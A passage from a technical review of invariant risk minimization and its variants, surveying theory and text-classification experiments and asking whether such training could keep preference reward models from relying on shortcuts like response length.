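In high dimensions, nearly all draws from a normal distribution lie at a distance of roughly σ_e·√d_e from its mean. The construction places a ball of slightly larger radius around each training environment's shortcut mean and around the opposite point, which is the mean for the other label. The representation keeps only the wanted features inside these balls and keeps everything outside them, where the classifier gives the shortcuts the same weights that ordinary training would.

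If the radius is √ε times the typical distance, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

exp( −d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8 )

For 100 shortcut dimensions and ε = 2, this is fewer than 4 examples in a million. Only these examples contribute to the gradient penalty, so the penalty is close to zero, and the predictor can have a lower loss on them than the invariant one. In a new environment whose shortcut mean is far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls. The predictor then behaves like the ordinary one, and if the shortcuts have reversed strongly enough, it gets about 97% of examples wrong.

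The proof shows that a bad solution exists, but gradient descent may never find it. Still, the penalized objective cannot reliably distinguish it from the right solution. In a reward model, the failure would affect policy training, because a policy trained on the model's scores moves towards responses unlike those in the comparisons. Training environments that covered the whole space of shortcuts would prevent the failure, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that ordinary training would then work just as well.

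Lu and colleagues obtained a guarantee for nonlinear models by assuming more about the data. They assume that the hidden features follow a distribution from a general exponential family given the label and environment, and that the features produce the input in the same way in every environment. Their method, iCaRL, first recovers the hidden features up to simple transformations, then identifies the direct causes of the label and trains a classifier on those alone. They also assume no unobserved confounders, which would be hard to defend for preference data if users' expertise affects both the responses they receive and the ones they like.

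### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues used an example with a label Y and two features, each equal to +1 or −1, to show what the rescaling check in IRMv1 can miss. The stable feature X₁ differs from Y 10% of the time in every environment. The shortcut X₂ differs from Y 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other.

Under squared loss, a predictor has zero penalty when the average of its squared output equals the average of its output times the label. For the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, this means

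w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂

where a is the average of X₁Y, here 0.8, and b is the average of X₂Y, which differs between environments. The equation can hold for two values of b only if the terms containing b cancel on their own:

2a·w₁w₂ = w₂ and w₁² + w₂² = a·w₁

Setting w₂ = 0 gives two solutions: the invariant predictor, with w₁ = a, and the predictor that is always zero. Two more solutions have w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)). These exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, so the stable feature's error rate must be below 14.6% or above 85.4%.

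| | Weight on stable feature | Weight on shortcut | Loss, shortcut wrong 20% | Loss, shortcut wrong 25% | Loss, shortcut wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, λ without limit | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The IRMv1 predictor has zero penalty because two errors cancel. When both features are +1, its output is 0.96, slightly above the average label of 0.95 in one environment and 0.93 in the other. When only the stable feature is +1, its output is 0.29, below the averages of 0.38 and 0.50. Rescaling every output by the same factor cannot correct both errors. A classifier that could adjust the two outputs separately would have a lower loss in each environment, so this predictor violates the original IRM constraint.

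Raising λ here increases the weight on the shortcut from 0.25 to 0.33. Adding environments also doesn't help if the shortcut's error rate stays below 28% in all of them.

The same thing can happen with the Bradley–Terry loss, though in a narrower range of cases. Suppose raters choose the better response 95% of the time on both sites, and the longer one 90% of the time on one site and 80% on the other. A reward model with weights of 2.94 on quality and 2.04 on length then has zero penalty on both sites and a lower training loss than one that uses quality alone. Such a solution exists only if raters choose the better response more than about 92% of the time.

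In Kamath and colleagues' experiments with neural networks on Colored MNIST, IRMv1 failed less severely than the theory predicts. In the problematic setting, its test loss was about the same as that of ordinary training, whereas the exact solution would have done worse.

Sampling error also makes the constraint hard to satisfy. In a finite dataset, even the right feature has slightly different error rates in different environments, so usually no useful predictor meets the constraint exactly. Kamath and colleagues changed the right feature's error rate from 25% in all three environments to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and made similar small changes to the shortcut. As λ grew, IRMv1 at first behaved as it did with exact data, then abruptly began predicting zero for everything. A very large penalty is therefore safe only with a very large dataset.

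*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a similar collapse. With one optimization method, IRMv1 ended at a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data in two versions of Colored MNIST, the same loss as a model that gives every label equal probability. With another optimization method, its test loss on one version was 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for a model trained without the spurious correlation.

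### Why a close fit makes the penalty vanish

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved a bound that explains why the penalty almost disappears when a network fits its training data closely. Let the slope be the derivative of an environment's risk with respect to the multiplier w, and suppose that it changes by at most L when w changes by 1. Moving w against the slope by slope/L then lowers the risk by at least slope²/(2L). Since the risk cannot fall below zero,

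slope² ≤ 2L · risk

The left side is the IRMv1 penalty, so a risk close to zero forces the penalty close to zero, whatever features the network uses.

Similar training environments make the problem worse, because a shortcut that works well in all of them can bring the loss close to zero without much memorization. Yoshida and Slavakis observed the effect on Colored MNIST with ResNet-18, an image network with far more capacity than the task requires. The IRMv1 penalty approached zero during the last 50 passes through the data, but test accuracy was only 64.7%. Their variants had larger penalties and reached 66.8% and 68.1%.

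### Adding an information bottleneck

Even the exact IRM constraint may fail to remove a shortcut when the wanted features fully determine the label. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) analysed this case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, for linear classifiers that only need to get the label right. Suppose raters always choose the better response, and a reward model gives 2 points for quality and 1 for length. The model ranks every training comparison correctly on every site, so no other classifier has a lower error and the model satisfies the constraint. But if a policy then produces length differences three times as large as those in training, length outweighs quality.

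In this setting, ordinary training and IRM both succeed if new data contain only combinations of features that occurred in training, and both fail if the shortcuts can go beyond their training range. Ahuja and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee success if the wanted features can also go beyond theirs.

Their remedy is to choose, among the accurate invariant predictors, the one whose output carries the least information, as measured by its entropy. Entropy is hard to compute, so in practice they penalize the variance of the output, which limits how large the entropy can be:

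minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ risk_e + λ · IRMv1 penalty_e + γ · Var(Φ) ]

In the example, the point for length makes the scores vary more without improving any ranking, so the variance penalty discourages it. The penalty should also discourage the very large score differences that make the IRMv1 term vanish. But compression cannot replace invariance, because it favours a simple shortcut over the more complex features we want.

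Ahuja and colleagues compared the two penalties, separately and together, on image data. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | IRMv1 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST with label noise | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Colored MNIST without label noise | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Terra Incognita (animal photographs) | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
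| COCO (photographs of objects) | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The IRMv1 penalty was important when the labels were noisy, and the bottleneck was important when they were not. Using both was best or tied for best only on Colored MNIST. On the photographs, the bottleneck did better without IRMv1. The combination was also unreliable on a simulated classification task with noiseless labels. Its error was zero with three environments but 43% with six, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone. A designer who doesn't know whether their labels are noisy would still have to tune both penalties.

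### Extrapolating the penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis tried to make up for environments that are too similar. They first replaced the square of the average slope with the average of the squared slopes of individual examples. For comparisons with score difference D, this would be

J_e = E_e[ ( σ(−D) · D )² ]

J_e is never smaller than the original penalty, because positive and negative slopes can no longer cancel. It is also linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of the J_e values gives the penalty for a mixture of environments. Allowing negative weights extrapolates beyond the environments in the data. For example, with two environments and a minimum weight of −1, the first variant, mm-IRMv1, uses twice the larger J_e minus the smaller one. The second variant, v-IRMv1, adds the variance of the J_e values to their sum.

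In the quality-and-length example, J_e is 0.23 on both sites for the quality-only rule, but 0.16 and 0.42 for the pooled rule, so both variants favour quality. However, the right rule no longer has zero penalty, while a model that gives every response the same score does, so a large λ pulls all scores together. The variants also don't fully solve memorization, since J_e also goes to zero when the model ranks every comparison correctly by a wide margin.

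In a small simulated regression task with two environments, mm-IRMv1 had 72% less error than IRMv1 in the weights of the causal features and 56% less in the weights of the shortcuts. When the environments were more alike, the reductions were 29% and 18%.

On four image datasets, v-IRMv1 raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 69.3%, while mm-IRMv1 lowered it to 68.0%. Ordinary training averaged 48.4%, but almost all of its deficit came from two datasets with artificial colour shortcuts. On PACS, which has images in several styles, ordinary training reached 76.7%, ahead of IRMv1 at 75.5% and v-IRMv1 at 75.9%. On VLCS, which combines photographs from several collections, the three methods scored within one percentage point of one another.

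### Learning the strength of the penalty

Another line of work treats the IRMv1 penalty as a form of total variation, which measures how much a function changes and is widely used to remove noise from images while keeping sharp edges. Here the function is the risk, and the penalty measures how much it changes with the classifier. Earlier work in this line replaced squared slopes with absolute ones, which preserve sharp differences better. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) then proposed learning the penalty strength λ during training. Training adjusts the representation's parameters to reduce the loss plus the penalty, and adjusts a separate set of parameters that control λ to increase the penalty. In the paper's experiments, this did better than a fixed λ in most situations.

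Learning λ addresses the problem that held-out data from the training environments can favour the shortcut. But the convergence guarantee is weak. It requires steps that shrink so quickly that the parameters can move only a limited total distance, so they eventually stop changing whether or not they have reached a good solution. A learned λ also cannot restore a penalty that has vanished, because a slope of zero multiplied by any finite number is still zero.

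## Tests of invariant training on text classifiers

Published tests of invariant training on text have produced conflicting results, and much of the conflict comes from how the researchers chose their environments. Some researchers used existing divisions in the data, such as who wrote each review. Others sorted or edited the data so that a known shortcut was more reliable in one environment than in another. The models tested were text classifiers or language models that fill in missing words, and none was a reward model.

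### Environments that came with the data

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. Three of them consist of text or code:

- In Amazon, a model predicts star ratings from product reviews, and each reviewer is an environment. The test uses new reviewers, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.
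- In Py150, a model completes Python code, and each code repository is an environment. The score counts only the names of classes and methods.
- In CivilComments, a model decides whether an online comment is toxic. Mentions of certain groups of people can become a shortcut if toxic comments mention them more often. The score is the accuracy in the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

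| Test score, % | Amazon | Py150 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.8 | 67.9 | 56.0 |
| IRM | 52.4 | 64.3 | 66.3 |
| Group DRO | 53.3 | 65.9 | 70.0 |

IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training on Amazon and clearly worse on Py150. It gained ten points on CivilComments, but the invariance penalty did not produce the gain. IRM training drew equal numbers of examples from four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentioned Black identity. The same sampling without the penalty gave 66.2%, and balancing only toxic and non-toxic comments gave 69.2%. When Koh and colleagues tuned the penalty strength, the smallest value they tried did best.

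The penalty was unlikely to help because those four groups were also the environments, and each contained only one label. The best classifier for an environment with only toxic comments labels everything toxic, and the best one for an environment with no toxic comments labels nothing toxic, so no useful classifier can be the best in all four.

Dividing the Amazon data by reviewer doesn't isolate any particular shortcut, and reviewers may also differ in how they turn an opinion into stars. One reviewer gives five stars to shoes whose colour fades quickly, while another gives four stars to a product that tilts forward a little. If the link between opinion and rating changes from reviewer to reviewer, even the features the classifier should use fail the invariance test.

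Results on images were similar. In the benchmark study *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), carefully tuned ordinary training did at least as well on average as eight alternative methods.

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, had more success with existing divisions of the data. They adapted the game between environments, described earlier, to language models that predict hidden words. Each environment's classifier is an output layer on top of a shared network, and each turn updates both the classifier and the network. They trained on 11 sources from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and tested on nine others. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the hidden words better. With DistilBERT, a small pretrained text model, perplexity on the new sources fell from 31.5 under ordinary training to 30.3.

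However, perplexity fell much further, from 26.0 to 20.3, on held-out text from the training sources. Invariance alone probably doesn't explain this, because a model that ignores unstable features should predict its training sources worse. The extra output layers probably helped in some other way. A version that averaged the same layers but updated all of them on every batch reached 22.3 on the training sources, though it did worse than ordinary training on new sources. On GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, the average score rose only from 72.1 to 72.5.

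### Environments built around a known shortcut

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, also used the Civil Comments data but built environments of the kind IRM needs. They chose comments so that mentioning a given identity coincided with toxicity 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Half of the comments in each environment were toxic. A pretrained model turned each comment into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression used those numbers to classify the comment.

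| Test accuracy, % | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Mental illness or learning disability | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM helped for three of the four identities but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on data like the training data. Its accuracy stayed far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimated for a classifier that doesn't depend on the shortcut, even though they used test accuracy to choose their settings.

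The researchers then investigated which features IRM had used instead. They represented each comment as the sum of its word vectors, so longer comments tended to have larger sums. In a second version they averaged the vectors, which removes most of the information about length. IRM reached 62.3% with the sums but only 50.0%, no better than guessing, with the averages. They concluded that IRM had mostly learned to use comment length. The evidence is indirect, because averaging also shrinks the text features relative to the identity label they had added to the input.

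If they are right, IRM worked as designed, since length predicted toxicity about equally well in both training environments.

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested IRM in increasingly realistic stages on natural language inference. This is the task of judging how the second of two sentences relates to the first, as in MultiNLI. The first test was a toy version that used single letters in place of sentences and added another letter as a shortcut. When the shortcut was reversed in the test data, ordinary training got every example wrong and IRM got every one right.

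Next they used SNLI, a dataset of real sentence pairs, and put an artificial marker before the second sentence. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They trained all the weights of BERT, a larger pretrained text model than DistilBERT. For comparison, they trained a model on data without markers.

| Test accuracy, % | Trained without markers | Ordinary training | IRM |
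|---|---|---|---|
| Marker right 80% of the time | 90.0 | 93.5 | 92.3 |
| Marker right 33% of the time | 89.3 | 85.2 | 87.2 |
| Marker always wrong | 88.9 | 79.2 | 83.5 |

When the marker was always wrong, IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ordinary training had lost. There was also less accuracy to recover than in the toy task. The sentences alone allow about 90% accuracy and the marker only 80%, so even ordinary training favored using the sentences.

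The final stage used shortcuts that occur naturally in such datasets. Some words in the second sentence, like "never" in MultiNLI, predict the label. A second sentence that shares many words with the first also often follows from it. Dranker and colleagues could not set the strength of these shortcuts directly, so they trained a deliberately limited model for each one. For the first shortcut, this model saw only the second sentence. They used its predictions to sort the examples by whether the shortcut pointed to the right label, pointed to the wrong one or gave little information. They then mixed the examples to make environments in which the shortcut was right 70% and 90% of the time.

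On test examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% for the first shortcut. For the second, it raised the F1 score, which here weights both classes equally, from 62.7 to 64.1. Results with IRM varied by several points between runs, so the second gain in particular could be due to chance. Human annotators also disagreed more about the misleading SNLI examples, which limits how much any method could gain on them. On two other test sets designed to expose such shortcuts, IRM did no better than ordinary training on one and worse on the other.

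All the environments in this study differed by design in the strength of a known shortcut, so its small gains show that building such environments is not always enough. Grunenwald and colleagues also describe the study as finding little benefit, but mistakenly say it used text genres as environments.

Dranker and colleagues also varied the amount of data, the share of examples that contained the shortcut and how well the shortcut predicted the label. IRM tended to beat ordinary training when all three were high. With the word-overlap shortcut, it did so only at the largest data size tested. In the experiments with less data, some IRM runs had near-chance accuracy. A developer could detect these failures without test data, because accuracy was just as poor on the training environments.

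Peyrard and colleagues also ran two experiments with environments they constructed themselves. In the first, one environment had clean Wikipedia articles and the other had the full code of Wikipedia web pages. Invariant training reduced DistilBERT's perplexity on clean articles from 4.71 to 4.43.

The second experiment aimed to remove gender associations. The researchers left one part of a text collection unchanged and swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", in the other. They then measured how strongly the model preferred one gender in sentences that gave no indication of gender. Ordinary training removed most of this preference only if the two parts were about equal in size. Invariant training worked as well even when the swapped part was a tenth the size of the other.

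The training schedule may explain much of this result. The environments take turns supplying batches, so the small one affects the model as often as the large one. This balances the data, much as the sampling did in CivilComments, and ordinary training needed that balance here.

### Three ways for a shortcut to arise

Most of these studies did not distinguish shortcuts by their cause. Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether the cause matters. They passed each text through DistilBERT with its weights fixed, then trained a single linear layer on the 768 numbers it produced. Ordinary training and IRM adjusted the same weights using the same inputs, so any difference in their results came from the objective.

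The tests used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. The first two were treated as causal and the third as anti-causal, and the classes were kept balanced in every environment.

For each task, they created a shortcut in three ways:

- **From the label.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" and "of" throughout the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test data. They also made 20% of the training labels wrong, so that the text itself would not be a much better guide than the inserted word.
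- **By confounding.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. Its influence on the label was the same in both environments, but the word misreported the variable 1% of the time in one and 10% in the other. In the test data it always misreported it.
- **By selection.** They inserted nothing and instead chose examples in which an existing feature matched the label 70% or 90% of the time. For book reviews, the feature was a high star rating. For the other two tasks it was length: most of the romances in the training data had long descriptions and most of the thrillers had short ones, while the test data had only short romances and long thrillers.

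The table gives accuracy on the reversed test data, first for ordinary training and then for IRM.

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the shortcut still helped there. The gains on film genres support the earlier argument that IRM can work on anti-causal data when class proportions stay the same.

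One reason for caution is that Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty strength λ by accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed. A developer would not normally have such data, so the experiments show what IRM can achieve with a well-chosen penalty.

Second, the confounding results conflict with the paper's own search for λ, the penalty strength. In that search, ordinary training beat IRM in every confounding test at every λ. On news topics with 20% label noise, for example, ordinary training scored 81.4%, while IRM scored 77.0% at the λ used in the main experiments. The search averaged over two strengths of the shortcut, but the paper does not explain why ordinary training scored so much higher there than in the main results, where it scored 24.4%. The evidence is more consistent for shortcuts that come from the label or from selection.

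### The gap between environments and the noise in the labels

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied how much the two training environments differed. For shortcuts that came from the label or from selection, they kept the shortcut's average reliability at 85% and changed the gap in reliability between the environments. With no gap, IRM behaved like ordinary training. A small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy on the reversed test data tended to rise as the gap grew.

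The penalty formula explains why the gap matters. Take a two-class model that relies only on a shortcut with an average reliability of 85%. Its best weight is log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. If the reliabilities in the two environments differ by g, the slope of the loss is 1.73 · g/2 in one environment and the same with the opposite sign in the other. The two squared slopes add up to

total penalty = 1.73² · g² / 2 ≈ 1.5 · g²

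| Gap g | Environments | Total penalty | Penalty × 100 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 75% and 95% | 0.060 | 6.0 | 0.85 |
| 0.02 | 84% and 86% | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

At λ = 100, the value in the main experiments, the penalty is seven times the loss when the gap is 20 points, but only 7% of the loss when the gap is 2 points. Making the gap ten times smaller makes the penalty a hundred times smaller, so λ would have to be a hundred times larger to have the same effect. With finite data, a gap of 2 points can also be hard to tell from chance.

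Label noise mainly affected ordinary training. The next table covers shortcuts that came from the label. The results are again averaged over two shortcut strengths, with λ set to 100 for IRM.

| Share of wrong training labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews, ordinary training | 41.2% | 24.8% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Book reviews, IRM | 67.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| News topics, ordinary training | 80.7% | 64.5% | 41.0% | 30.9% |
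| News topics, IRM | 73.3% | 78.2% | 80.2% | 80.5% |

The researchers added the noise before inserting the words, so the text became a less reliable guide to the label while the shortcut stayed as reliable as before. Models trained the ordinary way came to rely more on the shortcut, while those trained with IRM kept using the text. With clean labels, though, ordinary training did better than IRM on news topics. The words of a news article usually make its topic clear, so the model barely needed the shortcut, and the IRM penalty only hindered training.

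Rater disagreement could have a similar effect on reward models. If raters often disagree about quality but consistently favour longer responses, ordinary training will give length more weight.

### Gender in biographies and actors in film reviews

Artificial words are easy to study but unlike most real shortcuts, so Grunenwald and colleagues added two less artificial tests. The first used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. In each task, the model had to tell a profession with mostly male biographies from one with mostly female biographies, such as physicians from nurses. The model was not given the person's gender but could infer it from names and pronouns.

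The association between gender and profession was real, but the researchers set its strength by choosing which biographies to include. The person's gender matched the one typical of their profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test data. The researchers also replaced a quarter of the training labels with wrong ones.

Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised mean test accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78% and improved it for every pair. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with the least similar (58.4% to 85.3%). Ordinary training relies less on gender when two professions are easy to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

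In the second test, the researchers replaced actors' names in 5% of the film reviews with Morgan Freeman, usually in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, usually in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. Unlike "moon" or "sun", these names may already have had positive or negative associations for the pretrained model.

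The researchers tested each review in three versions: unchanged, with the name that matched its sentiment, and with the name that did not.

| Accuracy, % | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged review | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Matching name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All versions pooled | 73.9 | 70.4 |

IRM made the model much less sensitive to the name, but pooled accuracy fell from 0.739 to 0.704. The pooled figure is partly misleading, because ordinary training gains accuracy from using the name when it happens to match. But accuracy on unchanged reviews also fell by more than 4 points, so the penalty removed some useful information along with the shortcut. A milder penalty of λ = 10 raised pooled accuracy slightly, to 0.745, but left most of the shortcut in place.

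The stronger penalty also affected the two names differently. With λ = 100, putting Morgan Freeman's name into a negative review still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, compared with 22.1 under ordinary training. Putting Adam Sandler's name into a positive review raised accuracy by 5.1 points, so the model had begun to treat his name as a sign of a good review. The average drop of 4.9 points obscures these opposite changes. A single λ can therefore leave one part of a shortcut in place while overcorrecting another. In a reward model, a policy could exploit an overcorrected feature as easily as the original shortcut, for instance by making its responses too short instead of too long.

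### Why the results differ

Much of the mixed record can be explained by whether the shortcut's reliability differed between environments. Length is the clearest case. In the toxicity experiment, it apparently predicted the label about equally well in both environments, and IRM seems to have relied on it. In the news and film-genre experiments, its reliability varied by design, and IRM largely rejected it. IRM can thus remove a feature like length as a shortcut or keep it as "stable", depending on how the data were collected or divided.

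The gains were much smaller for natural language inference, partly because ordinary training already did better on that task. Exposure doesn't explain the difference, since the environments there also differed in a known shortcut. When an inserted marker always indicated the wrong label, ordinary training still classified 79% of the SNLI examples correctly, compared with 12% of the book reviews in the corresponding test. The book reviews had deliberate label noise and a weaker signal in the text than the SNLI sentence pairs, whose labels were reliable.

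The studies also trained different models. Dranker and colleagues trained all of BERT's weights, whereas Grunenwald and colleagues trained one linear layer on fixed features. A single layer is much less able to fit its training data so closely that the penalty vanishes. Nobody has yet tested the two designs on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from full fine-tuning. Reward models usually have far more trainable weights than a single layer, so the larger gains are a poor guide to what IRM would do for them.

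Invariant training also needs more testing on environments that arise naturally. The Bias in Bios test used a natural shortcut but two artificial environments. Invariant training gave no benefit on the natural divisions in WILDS, and the gains on the Pile may have had other causes. A convincing test would start with an existing division of the data, measure whether a suspected shortcut varies across it, and only then apply IRM.

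The experiments with the largest gains also did not compare IRM with rival methods. To build their environments, the researchers needed to know the shortcut and how often it matched the label, and group DRO or simple reweighting could have used that information directly. CivilComments is the only text dataset discussed here on which researchers compared all three methods and IRM beat ordinary training. Both simpler methods did better than IRM on it.

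## What preference data would have to provide

To use invariant risk minimization on a reward model, a developer would have to divide the comparisons into environments that differ in how well the shortcuts predict the raters' choices, but not in how well the wanted features do. If the dataset records the information, the developer could divide the comparisons by rater, prompt source, the models that wrote the responses or the time of the comparison, but each of these has drawbacks.

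### Candidate environments

| Environments | Shortcuts that should vary | Shortcuts that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator groups | Tastes that differ between groups, such as a liking for jargon | Tastes that all groups share |
| Prompt sources | Features tied to the topic, such as a formal tone in answers to work questions | Habits the responding model has on every topic |
| Response generators | Habits of particular models, such as a strong model's long or heavily formatted answers | The raters' own tastes |
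| Collection rounds | Habits that change when developers update the responding model | Tastes of a stable pool of raters |

Splitting comparisons by which models generated the responses looks like the best way to test length. Suppose half of the comparisons pair a strong model that writes long answers with a weak one that writes short answers, and the other half pair a strong, terse model with a weak, wordy one. Raters who care only about quality would mostly choose the longer answer in the first half and the shorter answer in the second, so length alone would fail the invariance test. But if the raters simply liked long answers, that preference would be the same in both halves.

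Prompt sources are riskier because what makes an answer good depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. In the HH-RLHF preference dataset, raters judged helpfulness in one part of the data and harmlessness in the other.

A flexible model can also get around the constraint if the text identifies its environment, because the constraint only compares environments on inputs that have the same features. Suppose that in the earlier example with two websites, one site had only cooking questions and the other only legal ones. A reward model could then give length a weight of 2.20 on cooking questions and 0.85 on legal ones, the best value for each site. The IRMv1 penalty would be zero, and the loss would be lower than with quality alone. Response generators with a recognizable style could cause the same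 problem. Annotator groups would avoid it if every group rated the same mix of prompts and responses.

Developers often change several things at once between collection rounds, such as the responding model, the instructions to raters and some of the raters themselves. If response quality then predicts raters' choices less well, any of these changes could be the reason.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), which studies reward models for images and text, treats whole datasets as environments. The datasets differ in how people annotated them and which models produced the responses. The paper assumes they share the aim of faithful and helpful responses and that some representation predicts the labels consistently in all of them. It uses the environments for testing, training each reward model on one dataset and evaluating it on the others as out-of-distribution data.

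### Unequal noise between raters

Annotator groups have a different drawback: some are more careful than others. Suppose one group chooses the better response 75% of the time and another 65%. The best weight on quality is then log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for the first group and log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 for the second. No single weight suits both, so quality fails the IRM constraint even though both groups want the same thing.

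IRM can do worse than ordinary training. Suppose both groups also choose the longer response 60% of the time, and quality and length are independent given which response won. The best weight on length is then 0.41 in both groups. Except for a rule that gives every response the same score, the only weighted sum of quality and length with zero penalty uses length alone, so IRM would keep the shortcut and discard quality.

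If quality is the only feature available, a strong penalty makes the scores collapse. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from the two groups gives quality a weight of 0.85. The weight that minimizes the penalized objective is 0.78 at a penalty strength λ of 20, but only about 0.02 at λ = 100. In the two-website example, even λ = 100 did not remove length completely.

Adragna and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their toxicity data. They thought the label noise was probably spread unevenly over the comments, which could make toxicity look less stable across environments than it is.

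An obvious correction is to give each group its own noise level. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes an annotator's ability by a number β that multiplies the score difference:

P(rater prefers the better response) = σ( β · score difference )

If β is 1 for the careful group, it is 0.56 for the other, and the same weight on quality then suits both.

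This correction stops IRMv1 from working. The IRMv1 penalty checks whether multiplying all scores by some number would lower the loss in an environment, and β is such a number. If training fits the best β for every group, the penalty is zero no matter which features the model uses. For example, the longer response won 90% of the time on one website and 70% on the other. With a free β for each site, a model that used only length would seem to have found one stable preference, with noisier raters on the second site.

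The full IRM constraint could still detect the shortcut if the model used both features, because their relative weights differ between the sites. Length counts twice as much as quality on the first site and less than quality on the second, and no choice of β can make these relative weights match. A developer could also measure β separately by giving every group some pairs with a known right answer.

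Agreement rates alone are not enough to estimate β, because they also depend on how far apart the responses are in quality. In one example from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. Comparing responses to different prompts would raise this figure even with the same annotators, since the differences in quality would be larger on average. A group with a low agreement rate may be just as careful as the others but have harder pairs to judge. In that case, if the reward model measures quality on a graded scale, the best weight on quality is the same for every group, and the difference in agreement would not lead IRM to reject quality.

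### Learning rewards and policies from several environments

No published work appears to test IRM on a language reward model. The closest experiments involve inferring rewards from demonstrations, imitating experts, or applying other invariance penalties to language models.

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) adds the IRMv1 penalty to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. The method treats each expert, or group of experts, as an environment and assumes that all of them pursue the same goal, at least in part, and differ only in personal preferences. In a small grid world, three groups of experts walked from one corner to the opposite one by different paths, and one path was much more common than the others. Ordinary training overfitted the demonstrated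 paths, while the penalized reward accounted for the different routes.

The researchers also tested five simulated robots. For each one, they learned a reward from ten demonstrations, changed the robot's physical properties, such as body mass, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table shows the true reward the new policies earned after a change in body mass, with AIRL as the underlying algorithm. The smoothness penalty is a rival method that does not use environments.

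| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across three algorithms and five robots, the invariance penalty beat ordinary training in all 15 cases and the smoothness penalty in 14. But the smoothness penalty achieved most of the gain on three of the robots, so much of the benefit there may come from less overfitting rather than invariance. Results also varied widely between runs, and Ovinnikov and colleagues chose λ separately for each robot. Another weakness is that the demonstrations came from trained policies with random noise added to some of the actions, which is a poor stand-in for people with different tastes.

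In *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) learned a policy directly from demonstrations, without learning a reward. Their method, ICIL, splits each observation into a part that determines the expert's action and environment-specific noise. It trains the relevant part so that a classifier cannot identify the environment from it.

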